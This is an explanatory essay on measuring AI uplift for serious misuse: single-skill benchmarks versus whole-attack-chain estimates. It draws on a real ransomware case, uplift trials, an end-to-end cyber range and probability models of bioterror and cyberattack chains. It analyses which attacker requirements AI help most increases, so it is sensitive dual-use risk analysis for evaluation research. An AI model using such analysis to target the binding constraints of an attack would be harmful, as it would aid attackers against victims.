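# Single Skills or the Whole Chain: How to Judge AI's Contribution to Serious Misuse

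## What an attacker needs and what AI safety tests measure

Companies that build advanced AI systems, along with a few government institutes, test those systems for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone deliberately cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the release of a pathogen. Many of these tests cover one skill at a time, such as answering virology questions or exploiting a software flaw. A real attack requires several skills, as well as things other than skill. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the tests should score help with separate tasks or progress through everything an attacker has to get right.

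### One attack, from debt to bitcoin

In the spring of 2023 Ryan Goldberg was in debt. He managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, helping companies that hackers had broken into. According to CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat to commit string of ransomware*, Goldberg later told the FBI that an accomplice had recruited him to "try and ransom some companies". The accomplice was Angelo Martino, who negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims at another firm, DigitalMint. Kevin Martin, a colleague of Martino's, was the third participant.

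Ransomware is software that encrypts and steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment for its return. The three men got theirs from a group known as ALPHV or BlackCat instead of writing it themselves. The group vetted its partners and gave each of them a password-protected web panel with the software and a place to bargain with victims. In exchange, the men promised the group 20% of any ransom, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

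On May 13, 2023, the three attackers encrypted the servers of a medical device company in Tampa, Florida, and demanded about $10 million. The company paid $1,274,781 in cryptocurrency, according to the grand jury in *United States of America vs. Ryan Clifford Goldberg and Kevin Tyler Martin* (2025), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. After BlackCat took its cut, the three divided and laundered the roughly $1.02 million that remained. The grand jury said the group usually split a payment, passed it through a series of cryptocurrency addresses to hide its source, and then changed it into ordinary money. Goldberg put his share at $200,000, well below an equal third.

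The case shows five requirements. A requirement is anything an attack cannot succeed without, whether one person has it, a group shares it or someone sells it.

Intent is the wish to carry out the attack, which here came from debt. Technical skill got the men into the network and let them steal and lock the data. They had learned much of it in their day jobs and rented the rest. Target judgment is choosing whom to attack and how much to demand, and they did this badly. Between May and November 2023 they hit four more businesses, including a doctor's office (a demand of about $5 million) and a drone manufacturer (about $300,000), and none paid. Operational security is an attacker's ability to avoid being identified, stopped or arrested. Theirs worked for about two years. The FBI interviewed Goldberg in June 2025. Ten days later he took a one-way flight to Paris, and in September officers arrested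 him as he landed in Mexico City. He and Martin each got four years in prison. Monetization is turning access or stolen data into money that can be spent.

Martino also sold BlackCat attackers the confidential negotiating positions of his employer's clients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. These sales give some idea of what target judgment is worth. Five of those clients paid a total of $75.3 million, including $26.8 million from a nonprofit, according to the charges as totaled in The Insurer's *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations*. The comparison with the Tampa ransom is rough because the victims were different organizations and nobody knows what they would have paid if Martino had kept quiet. Still, knowing how much a victim will pay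 gives an attacker an advantage that hacking ability does not provide.

Other kinds of attack require less than profit-seeking crime. A terrorist doesn't need to make money from the attack, and one who expects to die or accepts prison may not need to escape. Even that attacker needs operational security to avoid detection before acting, possibly through months of laboratory work. But a test built around profit-seeking crime could still overstate the obstacles a terrorist faces.

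### Three kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that the model does alone. It is quick and can easily be repeated with the next model. AI has done very well on benchmarks for some time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, puts these models ahead of PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. But a benchmark doesn't involve an attacker, so it can't show what a person would manage to do with the answers.

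In a trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, then compare the results to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from using AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has applied the term to gains from one model version to the next, which involve no human. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer even for proper trials, because in some of them AI did not improve people's work.

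The control group works without AI, and its results show what would have happened anyway. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI chatbots, and the other half had the internet. A comparison with people who had no tools would have attributed to AI the help that a search engine already provides. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for a further comparison, with the AI working alone, to catch cases where the person merely passes on what the model wrote. Participants in the control group may also secretly use AI, since it is free and easy to find, which makes the measured uplift smaller than the real one.

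The third kind of test is an end-to-end exercise, in which a model or a team has to complete a sequence of steps, each depending on the ones before. The AI Security Institute runs one called The Last Ones, a simulated break-in to a corporate network in 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI to finish it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since superseded, followed in spring 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level single tasks and completed the 32-step break-in in 2 of 10 attempts. Some drop is expected, since every step of the break-in has to work.

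The Last Ones is end-to-end only in the sense that it covers a whole intrusion. The institute supplies the target, and a successful run finishes inside a mock network, so the test leaves out negotiating a ransom, laundering money and avoiding the police. Of the five requirements in the Tampa case, it tests technical skill very thoroughly and the other four hardly at all. Adding human participants to a test doesn't make it cover more of an attack either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 57 people without a background in biology work through biology benchmarks, so it measures human performance on separate skills.

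### Reading the numbers

Trials often report a risk ratio, which is the share of the AI group that succeeds divided by the share of the control group that succeeds. (The name comes from medicine and has nothing to do with the risk of misuse.) Vaccaro and colleagues propose the same division for any measure of performance, such as accuracy or speed:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people alone}}$$

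*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies and reports that the novices in the biology benchmark study were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. A value of 1 would mean that AI made no difference.

Any such figure comes with a confidence interval, usually set at 95%. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed with AI and 5 of 100 without it. The risk ratio is 2, but the interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.6, so the result is compatible with anything from AI reducing the success rate by about 30% to AI multiplying it more than fivefold. Trials of this size are normal. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the people running them, the median had 110 participants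 in total.

Ratios also don't show the starting point. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give a ratio of 5. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That seems right if the task really is impossible without AI. It is less certain in a small trial, because zero successes among 20 people is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

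Researchers also disagree about how much doubt to accept. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a strict standard for new claims that AI causes an effect, under which chance alone should produce a result that large less than one time in 200. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the conventional standard of one in 20 and focus instead on recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They reason that missing a danger does more harm than raising a false alarm. Their priority is the better one for tests of catastrophic misuse, though it requires larger trials than most groups have run.

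### Capability and risk

Even a precise test of a skill measures only capability, meaning what a model can do or help someone do. Risk also depends on how often people will use that capability for harm and how much damage follows. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) use the example of phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails to trick people out of passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A separate industry count rose gradually until March 2023, then fell suddenly when a service that gave away free web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the work of writing emails was probably not what had limited phishing.

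This evidence is only suggestive. The figures cover the first year or so of weak models, and the paper acknowledges that criminals may have been slow to adopt them. The paper's other phishing example may be more instructive. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing an AI-written email is measures the wrong thing, because the scammer's difficulty is identifying gullible people.

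The gap runs in both directions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that a model with a high score on virology questions has not shown that it can help anyone carry out harmful work, and equally that a low score can hide dangers that appear once a motivated user connects the model to other tools. The federation breaks the problem down with two rules of thumb:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

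$$\text{Threat} = \text{Intent} \times \text{Capability}$$

These formulas are aids to thought, and nobody should put numbers into them uncritically, because the terms influence one another. Attackers adapt when defenses improve, for instance. But multiplying the terms does capture the fact that even a very capable model would pose no threat of misuse if nobody wished to misuse it.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) treats the likelihood of misuse as depending on the skills, resources and intentions of the people involved as well as on the model. It separates three questions: whether a system can serve a given malicious purpose, how well it does so, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. Benchmarks and trials can help answer the first two. Answering the third requires investigators and records of real incidents, and those records are incomplete because criminals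 hide what they do.

The Tampa group shows how much an AI's contribution depends on who uses it, even when its benchmark score stays the same. An AI with a perfect score on breaking into networks would probably have changed little for Goldberg and his partners, because they could already break in. They failed when four victims refused to pay, and again when the FBI found them. Someone with Goldberg's debts but none of his training could never have attacked anyone alone. The same AI might give that person a working criminal method, or it might get them only as far as a locked server and a ransom they don't know how to launder.

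### What the dispute is about

A single-skill score is a test result for one task, such as answering virology questions or exploiting one software flaw. A whole-chain score is a result or estimate for meeting every requirement from intent to harm. The choice between them matters because developers have said they will add safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability.

Two of the main views differ on what limits harm today. One is that plenty of people want to do serious harm but lack the skill, so an AI that supplies the skill removes the main thing stopping them. The other, held by some cybercrime researchers, is that skill was never the main limit on ransomware, since criminals could already share the work or buy what they lacked.

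Some researchers would have AI safety tests score single skills, which they say can be measured early and reliably enough to act on. Others would score the whole chain, because harm follows only when an attacker meets every requirement in the same attack.

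## How the requirements for an attack multiply

Meeting every requirement in the same attack is what probability theorists call a conjunction, and its probability comes from multiplying. Let $S_1$ stand for getting past the first step of an attack, $S_2$ for getting past the second, and so on up to step $n$. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(S_i \mid S_1, \ldots, S_{i-1})$$

The large symbol means "multiply", and the vertical bar means "given that". So we multiply the chance of passing the first step by the chance of passing the second among those who passed the first, then by the chance of passing the third among those who passed both, and so on. This is the chain rule, and it holds for any events in any order.

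People tend to remember to multiply the shares but forget that each share must be measured among those who passed the earlier steps. Suppose 10% of would-be extortionists can break into a company's network, and half of those can also launder a ransom. Then 5% can do both. Suppose also that only 8% of all would-be extortionists can launder a ransom. Multiplying 10% by 8% would give 0.8%, less than a sixth of the true figure, because people who can break in are more likely than others to know how to launder money.

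Getting from a single attack to a year's harm takes three more quantities:

$$\text{Expected harm} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds its estimates from these four factors, and GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a similar chain, from the number of actors to the number of deaths. An AI that doubled each factor would multiply expected harm by 16. The warning about averages applies here too, because attackers who succeed often probably also try more often and pick richer victims. If so, multiplying the average of each factor gives too low a total.

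### An invented country

Take a country of 10 million people in which every number is invented. One person in 10,000 wants to commit a cyberattack for money, which makes 1,000 people with intent. Of those, 1% have the technical skill, 10% have operational security, 20% have target judgment and 10% can manage monetization. Assume for now that the traits are independent, so that a person who has one is no likelier than the others to have another. The expected number of full attackers, meaning people who have everything, is

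$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.02$$

About one such country in 50 would contain a full attacker. Then an AI comes out that raises the share with technical skill to 50% and helps with nothing else. Put 0.50 in place of 0.01 and the answer is 1, a rise of 50 times. The chance that the country has at least one full attacker goes from about 2% to about 63%. (It isn't 100%, because an average of one allows for none in some countries and two or three in others.)

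That result depends heavily on how many people with intent already had access to the skill before the AI arrived. Suppose they could already hire hackers, so that 40% of them had access to it. This is unbundling, where an attacker can buy a requirement separately instead of possessing it personally. The country then had 0.8 full attackers before the AI, and the AI brings the number to 1, which is 1.25 times as many.

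Alternatively, the traits might go together. On average, two of the 1,000 people have the three traits other than skill. If those two were already skilled, perhaps because one career in computer security had taught them everything, the number of full attackers in the country stays at two after the AI arrives. Another 490 people can now break into networks, but they each still lack at least one of the other traits.

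Having one trait can also make another less likely. Good programmers can earn a comfortable living legally, so skill may be rarer among people who want to rob companies than among people in general. If only 0.1% of the 1,000 had skill, the number of full attackers would rise from 0.002 to 1, a 500-fold increase.

| Situation before the AI | Full attackers before | Full attackers after | Increase |
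|---|---|---|---|
| 1% have skill, traits independent | 0.02 | 1 | 50 times |
| 40% can hire skill | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 times |
| The two people with the other traits already have skill | 2 | 2 | none |
| 0.1% of those with intent have skill | 0.002 | 1 | 500 times |

The AI is equally capable in every row. If 1% of ordinary volunteers in a trial managed the break-in alone and 50% managed it with AI, the risk ratio would be 50. That figure would be correct for the break-in, but it would match the growth in full attackers only in the first row. To get close to the figure in the second row, the researchers would have to let the control group hire a hacker. To get close to those in the third or fourth, they would have to know how skill is distributed among people with criminal intent, who don't volunteer for trials.

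The starting share also limits how much help with one step can do. If a fraction $p$ of people pass a step now, help that lets everyone pass multiplies the number of successes by $1/p$. If skill starts at 1%, the limit is 100 times, and if it starts at 40%, the limit is 2.5 times. Even if an AI made all 1,000 people expert hackers, the invented country would have only two full attackers.

The same reasoning shows which requirement is the binding constraint, the one that would increase harm most if it were easier to meet. When skill is at 1%, it is the binding constraint. Once 40% can hire it, operational security and monetization become the binding constraints, since each is at 10% and could still rise tenfold.

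The ceiling assumes that the other requirements in the chain stay the same, which may be wrong in either direction. Easy hacking could tempt people who had never considered it, and if the number with intent rose from 1,000 to 10,000, that alone would mean ten times as many full attackers. But the 490 newcomers may be more careless than the ten who had to learn the skill themselves, and then the police would catch more of them.

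If the AI raises all four traits other than intent to 50%, the expected number of full attackers is $1{,}000 \times 0.5^4 = 62.5$, or 3,125 times the original 0.02. Most of that increase comes from raising the traits together. Raising skill alone to 50% added 0.98 of an attacker. If the other three traits are already at 50%, the same improvement in skill raises the expected number from 1.25 to 62.5. A hacking benchmark would give the same score in both cases, though the second improvement adds more than 60 times as many attackers.

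### More than one way through

So far every requirement has been an AND step, one that an attacker has to pass. Many real steps offer a choice instead. A burglar has to get in and get out, but can get in by the door or the window. Security engineers draw these choices as an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. The attacker needs every branch at an AND step and only one at an OR step.

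*Security Threat Assessment of an Internet Security System* applies this arithmetic to the parts of a network. For one part, an attacker had to cause three failures with estimated chances of 18%, 25% and 40%, which multiply to 1.8%. For another, any one of three failures was enough, with estimated chances of 10%, 5% and 40%, and the method uses the largest, 40%.

Taking the largest suits an attacker who knows the best route and tries only that one. An attacker who can try them all does better. If the routes are independent and route $j$ works with probability $r_j$, then

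$$P(\text{at least one works}) = 1 - \prod_{j}(1 - r_j)$$

which gives 49% for the same three numbers. Repeated attempts follow the same formula. A criminal with a 5% chance against each company has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten tries, provided that a failed try doesn't lead to an arrest.

AI can give people a new way to meet a requirement they could already meet in other ways, so its contribution depends on how many of the people it helps already had another way. When the share with skill in the invented country rose from 40% to 50%, the AI was mostly helping people who could have hired a hacker anyway. If it helped half of everyone, whether or not they could hire one, 70% would have skill and the number of full attackers would rise from 0.8 to 1.4.

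Forming a group also turns some requirements into OR steps, because only one member has to meet each of them. If the 1,000 people, without AI, form 200 groups of five, the chance that at least one member of a group has technical skill is 4.9%, compared with 1% for one person. The chance is 67% for target judgment and 41% for monetization. Operational security stays at 10% for the group because one careless member can expose the rest, and if anything that figure is too high for five people who all have to keep quiet. On average, the country then has 0.27 groups that can meet every requirement, compared with 0.02 individuals, so cooperation alone multiplies the number of capable attackers by about 13.

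The formula for several routes fails when one route affects another. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* describes two paths to failure in which the first step on either prevents the first step on the other, so only one path can ever be followed. Criminal routes can also share a point of failure. If a hacker for hire and a money launderer both advertise on one website, the police can remove both by closing it, so the attacker has fewer independent alternatives than a list would suggest.

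Attackers also choose their route, whereas accidents happen by chance. A US National Academies report on bioterrorism risk considered the assumption that al-Qaeda would pick whatever did the most damage by the measure American officials cared about most, such as deaths, and noted that other terrorists may have different priorities. For a safety test, this means that closing the best route lowers the risk only to that of the next best one. If a chatbot refuses to help with a break-in but the user can hire someone almost as good, the refusal lowers the risk only slightly.

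### Strong actors, weak actors

Those who might attempt a biological attack range from lone amateurs to governments, and their chances of success differ at every step. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple risk chain model to find out which kind of actor deserves more worry. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarizes the chain as starting with a malicious, misguided or irresponsible intention, followed by a biological idea, data such as a genome, a live organism, testing and finally release.

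Each actor in the model has a certain power, which covers resources of every kind. Power follows a power law, meaning that numbers fall off steeply as power grows: many hobbyists, fewer laboratories, a handful of states. The chance of passing a step follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for weak actors, climbs through a middle range and levels off near certainty for strong ones. If $f(x)$ is the number of actors with power $x$ and $s(x)$ is their chance at each of $N$ equally hard steps, then the expected number of successes from actors of that power is

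$$f(x) \times s(x)^N$$

Weak actors are far more numerous, but powerful actors are more likely to complete every step. Sandberg and Nelson found that when an attack requires many steps, any attack that does occur is likely to come from a powerful actor. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

A hypothetical example with two groups shows how quickly that can happen. One group has 10,000 weak actors, each with a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and the other has 10 strong actors, each with a 90% chance.

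| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

An AI that carries out a step for anyone who asks has in effect removed that step. Going from six steps to four raises the total only from 5.3 to 7.6, but removing two more raises it to 108, nearly all of it from people who had been no threat before. Someone who watched only the total would have had little warning of that jump after the first two steps were removed, whereas separate scores for the four skills would have shown four equal advances. This is a good reason to measure single skills as well as the total.

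These groups also show how badly population averages can mislead. The average actor here has about a 10% chance at each step, since weak actors make up nearly everyone. Raising that average to the sixth power and multiplying by the 10,010 actors gives about 0.01 successes, roughly 500 times too low. The steps are independent among actors of equal power, but they are closely linked across the whole population because a government that is good at one step is good at the rest.

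When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most, as Sandberg and Nelson also found. This is because help with a step can multiply the chance of success by at most $1/p$. Suppose an attack has five steps that 90% of actors pass and one that only 1 in 10,000 passes. Perfect help with all five easy steps would make success 1.7 times as likely, while perfect help with the hard one could make it 10,000 times as likely. Sandberg and Nelson advise governments to make sure the steps stay hard and that nobody can easily bypass them.

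Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thinks biology has such a step. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, he argues that a global catastrophe would require an agent that spreads by itself, that is new to the people defending against it, and that its maker has improved through many rounds of design and testing. Whether an agent spreads depends mostly on its hosts and surroundings, so nobody can calculate it from the design. The maker would have to test for it again after each change. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the ones before it.

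If so, the threat comes only from rich organizations that intend harm, not from lone amateurs or careless researchers. Governments mostly have easier ways to fight, which leaves ideological groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. AI wouldn't get them past the hard step, because they would lack real-world data, which no amount of intelligence can replace. Montague therefore wants governments to put less effort into restricting access to biological tools and more into detecting the large programs that such testing requires.

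Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says believe that weak actors together make up most of the danger. Their model gives that result for short chains but the opposite for long ones. Montague acknowledges that they also allowed that one very hard step could change the answer. The two sides agree on the structure of the chain but differ over the size of one number in it.

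Nobody has measured that number, so Montague offers a theoretical argument, and the estimate is loose, ranging from tens of thousands to tens of millions. The chain also includes an OR step, because an attacker could instead use a known disease, whose spread needs no testing. Montague answers that defenders would know the disease too and might already have vaccines and treatments, so the harm would be smaller. That seems right for a disease like smallpox, but the argument then rests on the damage per success rather than the probability of success. An attack that did a hundredth of the damage but was a thousand times as likely to succeed would account for ten times as much expected harm. Montague's case is strongest for the very worst events, and he limits it to those. For lesser attacks, help with the earlier steps could matter a good deal.

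### Long chains of guesses

Most of the numbers in a chain like this are guesses, and some critics think that multiplying guesses makes almost anything look unlikely. Their favorite example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplied together, those chances come to 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied 74%. Trump became the nominee that summer.

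Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. He objects mainly that people multiply the wrong probabilities. A candidate who has won four stages has proved stronger than expected, so the estimated chance of winning the fifth should be above 50%. Even people who know this don't adjust enough, Yudkowsky adds, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. He also says that people overlook other ways of reaching a stage and avoid extreme probabilities such as 95%, which lets a skeptic push any probability toward zero by listing more stages.

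All three mistakes are easy to make about attackers. Under the chain rule, an expert estimating the chance of avoiding arrest should consider an amateur who has already entered a hospital's network and copied its files without setting off an alarm. That person is probably more careful than most amateurs, but the expert will probably picture a typical one. Reluctance to give extreme numbers also causes errors. If an attacker has a 90% chance at each of ten steps, the chance of passing them all is 35%. An expert who cautiously says 70% for each step ends up with 2.8%, about 12 times too low.

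Some readers objected to the word "fallacy". Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because one route was far likelier than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use, and evidence of whether it had helped, before anyone called it a fallacy. Another reader recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions down like this all the time.

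Kaufman's defense doesn't fully solve the problem. His figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. One commenter pointed out that anyone who saw that happen ought to suspect that cryonics had become a big, successful business, which would improve the odds at most of the later stages. Adjusting some 30 separate guesses for surprises of that kind is hard, and Kaufman may not have managed it. The entry *multiple stage fallacy* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, is more careful than Yudkowsky's original post. It calls the fallacy "purported" and allows that a low early estimate for Trump may have been reasonable. On this reading, Silver's more likely mistake was to imply that even after passing four stages, Trump would have no better than even odds at each of the last two.

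The objectors are right about the mathematics, since the chain rule holds for any number of steps. Yudkowsky is also right that people often put poor estimates into it. But these errors don't always make harm look too unlikely. An expert who avoids extreme numbers will avoid very small probabilities as well as very large ones. If Montague's hard step has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and a cautious expert writes down 5%, the estimate of harm will be 500 times too high, which would far outweigh the twelvefold error in the other direction.

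Even without experts' influence, people can overestimate how likely a chain of events is. Psychologists have claimed that they do this with independent events because they don't multiply the probabilities at all. The blog post *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain this, since events in everyday chains are seldom independent and passing one stage is a good sign for the next.

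OR steps are prone to a different bias, which *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes as the mirror image of the first. A writer who wants an event to look likely can list many routes to it and slightly overestimate the chance of each. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 10%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 40%. Warnings about AI misuse often list many things a criminal might do, just as reassurances often list many things a criminal would have to get right.

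A modeler can guard against some of this by asking experts about people who have already passed the earlier steps, and by asking for other routes before any numbers. The National Academies point out that the conditional probabilities in an event tree, a diagram of what can follow from each event, may also come from equations or simulations instead of expert opinion. The best check is to compare the product with something known. For ransomware, a modeler can see whether the chain predicts roughly as many successful attacks as victims and police record in a year, allowing for unreported ones. Nobody is known to have caused a pandemic on purpose, so a chain for a deliberate pandemic has no total to check against, and a guess that is wrong by a factor of 500 could go unnoticed.

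## The view that AI gives skill to people who want to do harm

Perhaps no one has deliberately started a pandemic because the few people able to do it haven't wanted to, and the people who might want to haven't known how. If so, lack of skill has been the main limit on the worst kinds of attack.

### Motive without ability

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes this case at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026. He starts from the premise that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that only a small number of highly trained people have had the ability. In his example, a disturbed loner might attack a school but could hardly start a plague.

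Amodei suspects that people with the skill to do serious harm are less likely than others to want to do it. Someone able to release a plague probably has a PhD in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality. That person has a lot to lose and nothing obvious to gain from killing strangers.

There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the mail, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei thinks such cases become famous because they are so unusual. He adds that none of these attackers used a contagious disease because they could not make or obtain one. This assumes they would have wanted to, but Kaczynski chose his victims individually and would have had no use for an epidemic.

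Amodei thinks AI could break the correlation by raising the loner to the level of the virologist. He worries mainly that, over weeks or months of conversation, an AI could help an ordinary person through a long process and work out what went wrong whenever a step failed, much as technical support does with a broken computer. He is less worried about a chatbot revealing some secret fact. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Amodei doesn't give the starting likelihood, so the increase is hard to interpret, but models have improved a good deal since then. By January 2026 the company believed that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process.

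Amodei took the idea from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, contrasted nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and protected information, with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that small groups or even individuals would be able to misuse these newer technologies, because they would need only knowledge and not large facilities. Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and suggested that society give up whole areas of technology, a remedy Amodei considers too pessimistic.

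More than 25 years have passed without an attack of the kind Joy feared, although the internet has made far more scientific knowledge available. Amodei thinks this is because published knowledge was never enough. Anyone can download a genome, but some important steps and much of the practical know-how can't be found with a search engine. If he is right, the absence of such attacks since 2000 isn't very reassuring, because AI would supply the missing steps and know-how.

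The security expert Bruce Schneier reached a similar conclusion from the history of hacking in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026). He argues that skill and ability were the same thing until computers separated them. In 1998, seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. This was partly bravado, but the abilities they did have came from understanding the machines. The "script kiddies" who came later understood very little and ran tools that other people had written. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier expects AI to make it grow much faster, since many current models can break into a network with minimal prompting.

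Schneier doubts that safeguards will hold for long. People can run open models on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request or report it to the police. Developers also cannot simply leave out the dangerous knowledge, because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. Open models are some months behind the leading companies' best, though Schneier rates them as equals, and this lag only delays the problem he describes.

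One reader of Schneier's blog objected that the number of script kiddies hardly matters, because a defense that stops one of them stops them all. This is a good point when the attackers all use the same tool against the same flaw, but a weaker one if an AI can look for a different way in for each attacker.

### Why skilled people rarely attack

Any doctor knows how to poison someone, and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. Schneier believes this is because the long training needed to acquire such skills also instills a moral code. People who get the ability from AI skip that training and don't belong to a profession whose rules might restrain them.

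Some of Schneier's readers thought that training mostly selects people instead of changing them. A commenter called Winter pointed out that becoming a doctor can take more than a decade, and that a would-be killer would have to hide dangerous impulses all that time from teachers who tend to fail students they find alarming. Winter cited a medical student in Rotterdam who killed his neighbors and a professor after his teachers held back his diploma because they considered him unfit. Another regular commenter, Clive Robinson, argued that people who want to harm society generally want quick access to the means and don't have the temperament for a professional education. Amodei's description of a disciplined virologist with a career to protect is closer to their view than to Schneier's.

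The difference matters because AI can replace some of these things and not others. If training restrains people by teaching them ethics, those who get the skill from an AI lack that restraint and are as likely as anyone else to have the patience to use the skill. If training weeds out the impatient, many of the people whom AI newly equips will be those who would have dropped out of medical school. An AI can give them the knowledge, but they may also give up on a harmful project before finishing it. Skilled people may also behave well because they stand to lose a career. Someone who gets the skill from an AI has invested nothing in acquiring it, so that deterrent would disappear.

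Neither Schneier nor his readers offer data. A fair test would follow applicants whose admission to the same training was decided by chance, and compare how many of those accepted and those rejected turned violent. Very few in either group would, so the study would have to be enormous.

Amodei's argument doesn't depend on any of these explanations. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause a pandemic, that one in a million is able to, and that the two traits are independent. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected number with both is 0.008, so it would be unsurprising if nobody had both. If an AI then made everyone able, 8,000 people would have both. A negative correlation would make the proportional increase even larger, as in the invented country with the legally employed programmers, but the increase is a millionfold without it. The argument does depend on the 8,000 having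 lacked little besides ability.

### What criminologists would expect

Criminologists have long argued over whether making crime easier causes more of it or only affects when and how people commit it. Three of their theories lead to different expectations about AI.

Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish developed the rational choice perspective in the 1980s. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), a report for the British Home Office, explains that the perspective treats offenders as people with goals who weigh effort, risk and reward, though usually in haste and with poor information. Making a crime easier attracts more offenders and makes each of them more efficient, as happens in a store where shoplifting is easy.

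But the theory has to be applied to specific crimes, because offenders want specific things. A joyrider wants a car that accelerates well, while someone who sells parts may prefer an old one. By the same reasoning, an easier route to a biological weapon would be of no use to someone who wants revenge on one particular person. Felson and Clarke also say that offenders pay most attention to whatever is immediate. That usually makes them discount a distant prison sentence. In a project that takes months, however, the work comes first and the reward is distant, so the same shortsightedness should put many people off.

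Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson introduced the routine activity approach in 1979. It holds that a crime such as burglary happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The guardian can be a police officer, but a neighbor is often enough. The approach takes the supply of offenders as given and focuses on targets and guardians, so crime can rise even if nobody has become more inclined to commit it. According to Felson and Clarke, for example, the best predictor of annual burglary rates was the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year.

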